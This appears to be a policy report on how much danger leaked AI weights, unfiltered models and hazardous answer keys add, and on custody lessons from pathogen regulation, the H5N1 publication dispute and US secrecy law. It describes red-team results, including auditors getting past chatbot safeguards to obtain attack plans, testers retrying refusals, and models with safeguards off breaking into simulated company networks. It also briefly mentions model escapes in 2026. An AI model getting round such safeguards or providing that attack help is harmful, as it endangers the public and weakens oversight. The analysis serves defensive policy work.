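The worst way to lose control of a model is for its weights to leak, because nobody can withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same point about weights that developers release on purpose. Running a large model takes a cluster of expensive chips, which would stop many amateurs but not a foreign government or a rich criminal group.

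A developer can cut off leaked access, so the added danger depends on how long intruders have it and what they do with it. Closing their account does not undo a break-in they have already carried out, and they still know about any software flaws the model has found for them.

Leaked questions usually add the least danger, unless they contain a working jailbreak or name an obscure technique. For most question sets, a leak mainly makes the test invalid.

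Leaked answers and transcripts add the most danger when the information is not already published and a novice could not otherwise tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### The case that a leak adds little

Anyone who wants an unfiltered model can already make one by downloading an open-weight model and training away its refusals. A stolen closed model therefore adds only the difference in capability between the two, which is a matter of months. AISI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months by giving open and closed models the same tests. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

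Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different set of tests. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first public closed model with the same score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

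Refusals in open-weight models offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply tried again. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that people who run an open model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well.

Open models can also reach a dangerous milestone soon after closed ones. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

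But the same assessment also shows that an average can hide large differences. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so this is close to a comparison between Kimi K3 and a leaked model. On this test, a leaked model would have added a great deal to what Kimi K3 could do.

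Public chatbots give criminals another alternative. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The auditors asked two of the chatbots for help with a mass-casualty bombing and the other two for help with an attack on the electricity grid. All four responded with safeguards, such as refusing or suspending the account, but the auditors got round these with common techniques. Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan that the auditors judged feasible after consulting experts. The audit shows that the chatbots would help, but not how much better their plans were than ones a person could make with a search engine.

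Newer safeguards may be harder to get round. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the public product safer, but it also makes an unfiltered copy more valuable to criminals, because they can get less help from the public product.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hands-on biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers,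 so they were reduced-safeguard models.

Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a low-risk virus as a stand-in. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

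Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. Its planners expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and joining the separate tasks into one continuous process.

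The models are also old now. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, but that might change with a model that could watch a novice work and correct mistakes.

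AI may help more with planning than with laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. If one in ten people could do this with the internet alone, that increase would mean about one in three could do it with the model. But public models already provide some of that benefit, so the study's figure overstates what a leak of the same model would add.

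### The case that a leak adds a lot

The strongest recent evidence comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

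*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168. At that speed, intruders with two weeks of leaked access, as the Mythos Preview group had, could attempt 21 similar attacks one after another, or many more by running several at once.

A real company would be harder to attack in some ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's main limits. No security team was watching the network, AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI still considers the result a lower bound, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), because the models can probably do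 more than the test required.

The test did not measure added danger directly, since it included no open-weight model and no human attackers. But GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in July, so if it could not break in, an open model that trails by six or seven months probably could not either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large jump between the two generations, with GPT-6 Astra solving 86 of 226 hard challenges on real systems and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34.

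OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. GPT-5.6 Sol reached "High", the level below.

Developers' biology ratings are less alarming but still serious. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the company's threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. All these ratings compare a model with a fixed standard, so they would stay the same if somebody released an equally capable open model. They are evidence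 that an unfiltered version could do serious harm, but they do not show how much of that harm a leak would add.

Moonshot has acted as though some of this knowledge would add danger. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If other open-weight developers do the same, their models will catch up more slowly in hacking than in general ability, and a stolen closed model will keep its advantage for longer. But the new model was still far more capable at hacking than the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

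### How much time strict custody buys

If open models will match a closed model anyway, strict custody can only delay the danger. Suppose a developer finishes an unfiltered version r months before releasing the filtered product, and open models match the unfiltered version N months after the release. Thieves who take the weights t months after the developer finished them gain a head start of r + N − t months. The table sets r at one month and uses three values of N from the range of published estimates.

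| Open models catch up after (N) | Head start if thieves take the weights at once | Head start if they take them at release | Head start if they take them three months after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 months | 2 months | None |
| 4 months | 5 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 7 months | 8 months | 7 months | 4 months |

In the last row, strict custody helps for at most eight months, after which the developer could relax it. The real figure may be higher because the published gaps are measured between releases, and, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that keeps an unfiltered model for a year before release must also guard it during that year.

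The same method gives a rough estimate of how much time defenders would lose from sharing copies. At the 2% yearly leak rate used earlier, a single holder has about a 1.3% chance of losing the weights during those eight months. If a leak is equally likely at any time, the average head start is four months, so the expected loss to defenders is about a day and a half. With six holders, it is about nine days. These averages combine a large chance of losing nothing with a small chance of losing several months. A government that fears a single disaster may reasonably do more to avoid it than the average alone would justify.

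The delay is useful only if defenders use it. AISI calls it preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before criminals get similar tools. A company with approved access could use GPT-6.2 Astra to attack its own network every week for eight months for about $5,900, at $168 a run. Repairs would cost much more.

Finding flaws is often easier than fixing them. In a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. Organisations must then install the patches, and a hospital that updates its equipment once a year might gain nothing from eight extra months.

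In biology, defenders can probably do less in the time available. Governments can improve disease surveillance, stockpile treatments and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but these measures are slow. CSIS notes that an updated American screening framework, due in August 2025, remains unfinished. AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to other abilities, so the time available in biology could be longer or shorter than seven months.

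### Why answer keys are different

A stolen model loses its advantage when a public one catches up, but a leaked expert answer key may not. If the key contains a virologist's unpublished trick for making a procedure work, a new open-weight model makes that trick public only if the model can work it out. The trick also stays useful because nobody can change the biology of a virus to block it, whereas a software company can make a recorded attack worthless by patching the flaw.

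As models improve, a leaked answer key will add less danger, but the drop will be slower than the models' scores suggest. Mythos 5.1 easily beat the experts' average on the Virology Capabilities Test but still got many questions wrong. A novice who reads its answers has to guess which ones to trust, whereas specialists have checked every answer in the key. Someone with both the model and the key could also learn where the model tends to fail.

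An owner therefore cannot set a date for relaxing custody of an answer key from open models' lag behind closed ones. It is better to review each answer separately and relax custody when specialists find the same information in print, or when public models give it reliably enough that a novice would not need the key. Cyber answers could be released from custody sooner, when most users have installed the patch.

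### What would settle the dispute

Most studies compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. To measure what a leak would add, researchers would need to compare people who have an unfiltered closed model with people who have the best open-weight model with its refusals removed. A third group could try to jailbreak ordinary public chatbots. CSIS recommends testing novices, experts and organisations separately. This matters because a model that does little for a novice may supply the skill an expert lacks.

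Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one with 153 novices. If 6.6% of the comparison group finished the work, as in that trial, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of that rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. They could use fewer people by giving participants more time or by measuring progress through each step, because more participants would then record some success.

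Cybersecurity would be quicker and cheaper to study. AISI could remove the refusals from the strongest open-weight models and run them on Zero Energy with the same tools and budget as GPT-6.2 Astra. If they broke in almost as often as Astra, a leak of Astra's unfiltered version would add little to attacks of this kind. If they failed every time, AISI could repeat the test with each new open model and record how many months pass before one succeeds.

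The danger added by leaking an answer key needs to be measured in a separate experiment. Researchers could give two groups of novices the same public model and a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, then give one group the experts' answers as well. A large difference in the groups' results would justify keeping the real answers under strict custody even after open models had caught up with the closed one under test.

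## What the rules for dangerous pathogens and dual-use research show

Governments faced a similar custody problem long before AI. Vaccine researchers need live anthrax bacteria, but a terrorist could make a weapon from a stolen vial. The United States licenses hundreds of laboratories to hold such material, while only two laboratories in the world are allowed to keep smallpox virus. Biologists have also had to decide how to handle dangerous information, such as which mutations help a flu virus spread. An expert answer key for a hazardous test set is more like this information than like a vial.

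### How the United States licenses many laboratories

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program. It controls a list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Regulators must review the list every two years. One review removed five pathogens, effective January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2024).

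A laboratory that wants to hold anything on the list must register with the programme and state what it will hold, who will have access, what work they will do and where. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the laboratory must usually renew every three years. The laboratory also appoints a responsible official, who under the Code of Federal Regulations must have the "authority and control to ensure compliance".

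Everyone with access needs FBI clearance. The FBI searches electronic records for facts that legally bar a person, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country, and repeats the search every three years. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people who were barred, four of whom appealed and lost.

Users must keep an up-to-date inventory where they store the material. Virginia Tech's *Select Agent and Toxins* extends this duty to viral genetic elements and requires staff to rehearse their emergency plans every year. Laboratories need permission before each transfer, may send material only to a registered recipient, and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval. To leave the programme, a laboratory must prove that it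 has destroyed or transferred everything it held.

The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) added a stricter top tier, Tier 1, for the agents most likely to cause mass casualties or severe economic damage if misused. Laboratories that hold these agents must judge whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and monitor them afterwards. They also need at least three physical barriers between the material and an intruder.

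Most of these duties have an obvious counterpart for AI, though some would work less well.

| Duty for laboratories | Counterpart for AI material | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a list that regulators review every two years | Follow a list of restricted models and types of test set | Partly; regulators would have to update it every few months |
| Register and pass an inspection | Get approval as an evaluator | Yes, if approval takes weeks and not years |
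| Appoint a responsible official | Name one person for each unfiltered model and test set | Yes |
| Have the FBI check staff | Check people who query helpful-only models or read answer keys | Yes, though records reveal little about intentions |
| Get permission for transfers | Get permission before sharing a test set or moving weights | Only for holders who ask |
| Keep an inventory | Record every known copy and account | Partly; it would not reveal a secret copy |
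| Get approval for risky experiments | Get approval before retraining a model on weapons material | Yes |
| Prove destruction on leaving | Certify deletion | Weakly; nobody can prove that no other copy exists |

The comparison between pathogens and AI files is weakest for inventories. An inventory can reveal that a vial is missing, but it won't reveal that someone copied a file, because the original stays where it was. An inventory can also miss a pathogen theft, because a thief could take a few cells and grow more. But that takes skill and equipment, whereas anyone with access can copy a file in minutes.

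AI custodians should therefore watch what people do with files as well as count the files, for instance by limiting how much data may leave the server that holds the weights. They can also keep stored files encrypted and destroy the key when a project ends. Destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted.

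### What the laboratories report

At the end of 2024, the latest year with full official counts, the programme had 230 registered sites, 119 of which held Tier 1 agents. It had cleared 8,902 people, or about 39 per site. During the year it received reports of nine losses, 273 releases and no thefts.

These incidents were less serious than they sound. One site found its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as someone using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. A release can be a needlestick, an animal bite or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of the 273 releases made anyone ill. The programme also says that, since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory workers or made any member of the public ill.

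With 230 sites and no reported thefts in a year, the true theft rate could still be as high as 1.3% per site at the 95% confidence level. That is below the 2% leak rate in this report's earlier examples, but it is not an estimate for AI, because laboratories may have missed thefts and files are easier to steal unnoticed than pathogens. Still, hundreds of licensed holders operated for a year without a known theft, which is some evidence against the view that every extra holder brings disaster.

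The pathogen rules also show the value of compulsory reporting. The programme tracks how many sites and people have access, and every site must report even small failures, so it can calculate failure rates, which are missing for unfiltered models. These requirements would carry over in full to unfiltered models and hazardous test sets, however many organisations held them.

Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, reported 190 of the 273 releases, and their staff made up 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. A technician can open a patient's sample before anyone knows that it contains a listed pathogen. Once the pathogen is identified, an unregistered laboratory must notify the programme and then register, destroy the sample or transfer it to a registered site. Something similar will happen with AI, because an ordinary software company may find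 a dangerous answer in its chatbot's logs without ever having applied to test dangerous models. The same options would suit that company.

### What the rules cost

The number of registered sites has fallen in most years since 2015, and 105 sites withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The decline is only weak evidence that the rules drove research away. The three sites that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the material, although a laboratory that found the rules too expensive to follow could give the same reason.

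In 2010, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman looked for a clearer effect by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. Research on both grew, and new scientists kept entering the field. But federal funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Some of that increase may have come from the surge in biodefence money rather than the rules. The study suggests that strict licensing does not drive researchers out of a field if the government funds the research generously. Small AI evaluators have no comparable source of money, so the same burden could push more of them out.

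Delay would be a bigger problem for AI. Of the 15 applications the programme considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, and one it approved dated from 2019. A vaccine laboratory can perhaps wait five years, but an evaluator may have only a few weeks before a model's release. An AI scheme would have to approve organisations in advance and let them take on new models quickly.

Regulators can reduce the burden on laboratories by removing pathogens from the list. Three of those they removed in January 2025 were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that usually infect livestock. These were the three agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC in 2024, so the change affected many sites. The programme can also exempt weakened strains, though it rejected the only new request it received in 2024. Similarly, a test set could qualify for lighter rules if its most dangerous questions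 were removed.

The select-agent programme enforces its rules mildly. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations, and two sites were following voluntary plans to correct their problems. A paper summarised in the Pandora Report (2026) supports this approach, arguing for dialogue and consistency over punishment. Mild enforcement suits AI custody in one respect, because companies discovered several of the 2026 escapes by searching their own records, and a company that expected a heavy fine might not search. But a regulator also needs the power to act against a holder that hides a leak, and the select-agent programme can refer such cases for fines or criminal investigation.

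### An insider and a supplier

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the spores came from a flask at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that the sender was Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist in charge of the flask. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

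If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, locks and licences could not have stopped him, because he was allowed into the laboratory. He had worked with anthrax for decades and helped to analyse the letters. A criminal record check would not have caught him, which is why Tier 1 laboratories now have to keep monitoring their staff. He worked at Fort Detrick, a government laboratory, so moving material from companies to the state would not remove this risk. Moving it to a single custodian would reduce the risk only if fewer people then had access.

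This lesson also applies to AI, where custodians can keep better records than laboratories can. A scientist working alone at a bench leaves few records, but a developer can log every prompt to a helpful-only model. A system administrator who can both copy the weights and alter the logs could still hide a theft, so the person who manages the model should not also manage its logs.

In the 2015 case, Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax spores to other laboratories by mistake. It had treated the spores with radiation to kill them before sending them out for research and for testing detectors, but in May a company in Maryland found that its sample was still alive. The Pentagon traced suspect material from Dugway to nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, though nobody fell ill. When investigators retested 33 batches that Dugway had kept,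 17 contained live spores.

Dugway had checked its spores after irradiating them, but it tested only a small part of each batch and missed some that were still alive. The recipients trusted the label and handled the samples as if they were harmless. The CDC had made a similar mistake in 2014, when its scientists failed to kill anthrax bacteria before sending them to laboratories not equipped to handle live ones. As many as 84 employees had to take antibiotics or get a vaccine, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer.

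Irregular's faulty test environment has already shown that one supplier can spread an error across the AI industry. A mistake like Dugway's could do the same. If an organisation tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from a model, or the dangerous questions from a test set, but missed some and shared the result as safe, every recipient would have the same hazard and no reason to guard it. Recipients should therefore test a sample themselves before they relax their precautions. The Pentagon could have the laboratories destroy the spores, but the owner of a published test set could not have every copy deleted.

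### Smallpox at two sites

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two laboratories keep the virus. One is at the CDC in Atlanta and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian research centre near Novosibirsk.

According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, independent experts from around the world are supposed to inspect each laboratory that stores the virus every two years. They usually visit after staff have shut the laboratory down and decontaminated it, so that they can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. WHO then publishes their report without the sensitive details. The latest inspection in Atlanta ended in May 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). However, WHO lists no inspection of the Russian laboratory between February 2019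 and October 2023, a gap of more than four and a half years. An international inspector of AI models would face the same difficulty, because it could enter a developer's premises only if the host country let it in. But it could easily publish redacted reports as WHO does, which would answer some of the complaints about secret government testing.

WHO's *Smallpox* says that its member states decided in 1996 to destroy the stocks of smallpox virus in June 1999, but have kept them for research ever since. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) says that governments reviewed the question in 2011 and reaffirmed their earlier decisions. Some of this research is justified and has helped produce safer vaccines and new treatments. But there will nearly always be one more useful experiment, and an AI developer will nearly always want to compare next year's model with an old one. A custodian that means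 to delete a model should set a date when it will be deleted automatically unless an outside body agrees to an extension.

In 2014, smallpox virus turned up in a third place. On 1 July, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing a shared cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move, and found 12 cardboard boxes that nobody claimed. They held 327 glass vials from between about 1946 and 1964, six of which were labelled as smallpox virus. Tests showed that two of the six contained live virus, according to a briefing by the CDC's director reproduced in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*.

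The FDA (2016) found that no single person had been responsible for the room. It also found that it had missed two obvious chances to carry out a full inventory, when the world's laboratories gave up their smallpox in 1980 and when the select-agent rules took effect in 2003. The response was imperfect too. Five hours passed before anyone told the campus official in charge of such material, and a manager then carried the boxes to a secure laboratory by hand. WHO observers watched the CDC destroy the smallpox vials in February 2015.

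An outside panel chosen by NIH similarly concluded that researchers had seen the abandoned samples but no one had worried about them, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*. WorkTraining's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a federal notice that counts at least 100 such discoveries of listed agents at unregistered sites since 2003.

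For AI, the most important fact about the smallpox arrangement is that a central custodian controls only the copies that people know about and hand over. The FDA could eventually search every freezer it owned, but nobody can search every laptop and backup drive where a copy of a model or an answer key might be. A government that created a central store would first need every current holder to search fully for its copies, and OpenAI's six-day hunt for the running versions of one model suggests how hard that would be. The FDA's remedies would also help. Its scientists must now transfer or destroy their samples when they leave a laboratory, and every storage unit has a named person in charge.

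Physical custody also matters less once people can rebuild a pathogen from published information. In 2018, Canadian researchers described reconstructing horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company.

### The dispute over the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research groups submitted papers about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but kills many of those it does infect. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin submitted to *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads in people. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt in this way. The findings were a valuable warning to health officials, but the papers also described the mutations that let the virus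 spread.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that members spent five and a half weeks on them, exchanging hundreds of emails and holding more than 24 hours of conference calls. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the work. Butler and Ledford, in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, write that the board feared a bioterrorist attack, and also that full publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accident more likely.

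The board still wanted responsible scientists and health officials to receive the details if they needed them, for instance to look for the same mutations in wild birds. The journals agreed in principle to remove the details if the US government created a way to share them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

No such system existed, and the law made it hard to create one. CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study* explains that withholding the details for security reasons would have brought them under export controls, making them impossible to share. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting concluded that nobody could build a sharing system in time and favoured publishing the papers in full.

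The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific corrections. After the authors' clarifications, the majority no longer thought that the mutations produced a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild.

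International cooperation also mattered because flu researchers depend on other countries for virus samples, and those countries could object if the United States kept useful results to itself. WHO had raised this concern in December, warning in a statement listed in the National Academies' *Official Statements* that the research could undermine an international agreement on pandemic preparedness.

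The six dissenters reached the opposite conclusion about the virus. They thought Fouchier's altered strains spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original, so the paper would make misuse possible in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a contagious strain before it spread.

Clearer science was only part of the reason the board reversed itself. CTV News reports that one member would have preferred to keep the original recommendation and said the rest of the board felt the same. All 18 voting members agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive information to people with a legitimate need for it. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that Michael Osterholm, a member who criticised the decision, wrote that the board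 had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript". On 20 April the government accepted the board's advice, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*, and both papers appeared by the end of June.

The dispute applies almost unchanged to AI test material. Before a dangerous answer turns up, an owner that wants to restrict an answer key needs a secure place to keep it, a list of people who may see it and legal permission to share it with them. Otherwise the owner may have to choose between publishing everything and sharing nothing. The board also complained that it was far too late to start looking for dangers once a paper was ready for publication. By then the researchers, their colleagues and the journals' reviewers had all read the H5N1 results, and Fouchier had described his at a conference in Malta. An evaluator should likewise decide who will hold a test set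 before it pays experts to write one.

AI evaluators can withhold test questions from outsiders and publish only the scores, which are all the public needs. The flu researchers lacked this option because health officials had to read the list of mutations to use it.

### US dual-use policy since 2012

Dual-use research is work that people could use for good or harm. On 29 March 2012, the US government released a policy on the most worrying kind, which it calls dual-use research of concern. The policy required federal agencies to check the research they fund for this kind of risk, and to keep checking while the work continued. Later policies made universities responsible for some of this review and added a separate check on experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic.

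In 2024 the government combined these rules into a single policy, which was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and required the White House's science office to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

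The order left researchers uncertain about what they could do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that it was unclear how the order's definition fitted with the older category of dual-use research of concern. NIH still began terminating or suspending projects. The replacement policy took more than 14 months, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that the White House approved it on 20 July 2026.

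According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the new policy covers two kinds of research. It ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and places new restrictions on "international research of concern". For projects that may increase the harm a pathogen can do, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes independent assessments at a higher level, so the researchers and their university no longer decide alone.

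Earlier policies relied mainly on a list of pathogens, but the new U.S. policy is based on what the research could lead to. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the policy defines dangerous gain-of-function research by seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist treatment. Recreating an extinct pathogen also counts. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

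Defining danger by outcome would suit AI material better than listing topics. A list that named virology questions would miss a dangerous chemistry transcript, whereas a rule about information that helps a novice make a weapon would cover both. However, holders would have to predict outcomes before they knew which rules applied. A list is easier to follow, so regulators could publish examples alongside the general rule and offer a quick way to ask about unclear cases.

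The government enforces these policies mainly through federal funding. Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* describes duties for researchers and institutions that receive it. This approach would work poorly for AI custody because large AI developers can pay for their own research, while universities depend on federal money. The 2025 order also called for a strategy to govern research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. Rules for AI custody would need to cover such research from the start, through either legislation or conditions in government contracts.

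The gap between policies is also a warning for AI testing. If a government suspends tests with unfiltered models before deciding what rules will replace the current ones, developers will probably keep building models while nobody outside can check them. Existing tests should continue under the old custody rules until the new ones are ready.

### Tiered control of biological data

The newest proposals would control who holds the data that developers use to train biological AI models. Such a model might use thousands of measurements to learn which changes to a virus's genes make it spread more easily. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls that would treat this kind of data rather like sensitive health records, which approved researchers can study but not publish, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

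*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. The more a dataset could add to a model's dangerous abilities, the higher its level and the tighter the technical restrictions on it would be. Most biological data would stay open. A related article in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), recommends that governments and research funders restrict only a narrow set of pathogen data and reassess those limits regularly.

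The main objection is that nobody can tell in advance which data are dangerous. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that developers cannot pick out data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, say, which changes make a virus more harmful, but leave its useful predictions intact. The virus in a vaccine has to be harmless, so a model useful for vaccine design must recognise harmless viruses, and in learning to do so it learns a good deal about harmful ones. Excluding large amounts of data instead would damage legitimate research.

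Supporters can reply that they mainly want to control data that do not exist yet. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, favours managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years. She acknowledges that it is still unclear whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of data. The supporters' reply is reasonable because a government can restrict a planned dataset much more easily than one that thousands of people have already downloaded. But the controls would need a fast exception for outbreaks, when researchers everywhere may need data on a new virus within days.

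Tiers would work better for hazardous test sets than for training data. A model learns from millions of data points together, so the danger of any one is hard to judge. A test set may have only a few hundred questions, so two experts can read each answer and assign it to a tier by how much it would help a novice. They would still have to watch for answers that are harmless alone but together give a dangerous procedure, the same problem that makes training data hard to sort.

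## What secrecy and export rules show

Sorting test answers by danger achieves little unless the law requires people to handle them accordingly. The United States has three main ways to control information: classifying it as secret, requiring agencies and contractors to handle it carefully, and restricting its transfer to foreigners. None was designed for a dangerous model or test set that belongs to a private company.

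### Classification and the nuclear exception

President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. A helpful-only model that a company trains at its own expense doesn't meet the first condition, however dangerous it is. When a government centre tests that model in a classified environment, officials can classify the questions and transcripts, but not the weights on the company's servers.

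Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design and manufacture even if a private person worked it out. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, such information is "born secret" and only the Energy Department can declassify it.

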